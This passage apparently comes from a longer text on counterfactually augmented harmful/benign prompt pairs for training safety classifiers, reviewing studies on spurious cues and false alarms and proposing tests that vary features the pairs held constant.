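Researchers who studied edited training pairs for other language tasks objected that a model learns only about what differs between the two halves of a pair. The same objection applies to pairs of harmful and benign instructions.

A simple classifier shows why. Let it score a prompt by adding up weighted features, s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and call the prompt harmful when the score is above zero. For a harmful prompt x and its counterpart x′, the gap between the scores is

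s(x) − s(x′) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

If a feature has the same value in the harmful and benign halves of a pair, the classifier can't use it to separate them, even if it is a real sign of harm elsewhere.

Suppose the benign counterparts to requests about theft always change who is asking, from a thief to a shop owner, but never change how much practical detail the user wants. Training then teaches the model to rely on the claimed role and ignore the level of detail, so it may answer a shop owner who wants to steal from the shop next door. The edits can also strengthen a cue. "My shop" may have been rare in the original prompts, but if half of the new benign prompts contain it, the phrase becomes a strong sign of safety.

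Joshi and He (2022) demonstrated both effects in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, using a small theoretical model and two sets of human-edited pairs. The edited features were reliable, but training on the pairs could stop a model from learning other reliable features that the editors had left alone, and could make existing misleading correlations worse. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had earlier compared edited pairs with a similar number of ordinary examples in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, models trained with the edited pairs generalised no better, and some were less robust.

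*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* by Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), on detecting sexism and hate speech, provides the evidence closest to safety work. Models trained on edited pairs wrongly flagged harmless uses of gender and identity terms more often than models trained on the original data. The problem was worst when the edits changed only the words that directly expressed the hostility. Pairs can therefore increase false alarms on harmless text, which builders of safety data want them to reduce.

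Defenders of the method can point to *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), in which Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues scrambled different parts of the training texts. Models did worse on both familiar and new kinds of text when the scrambled passages were the ones human editors had changed. Scrambling the rest tended to improve results on new kinds of text. The editors had evidently found passages that matter to the label, which supports the claim that pairs direct a model towards the right features, but doesn't show that pairs direct it towards all of them.

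Another remedy is to vary the edits. Sen and colleagues found that mixing different kinds of edit reduced the extra false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same idea with its nine legitimate angles, and López-Ávila and colleagues apply it by asking for harmful halves that are sometimes blatant and sometimes borderline. Generated counterparts also change more of the text than the minimal edits in the older studies, so more features differ within each pair, but leaks are also more likely.

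Current models may also have less to learn from the pairs. The older experiments used much smaller language models, which had to learn most of the task from them. A recent model has already learned something about what theft is, and a few thousand pairs may be enough to teach it which distinctions matter under the policy. The results on political prompts give this reply limited support. The counterparts worked well on new pairs of the same design but did not improve results on XSTest, as the objection predicts.

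Builders can test for the problem by changing a feature that the training pairs held constant. For theft, they could write test pairs in which a shop owner asks both questions, one about recognising a trick with price labels and the other about using it in a competitor's shop. They could also add pairs in which the acceptable question comes from a customer, a journalist or a novelist who doesn't mention owning a shop. If a model does well on the original pairs and badly on these, the next batch of counterparts should vary the feature that the test changed.
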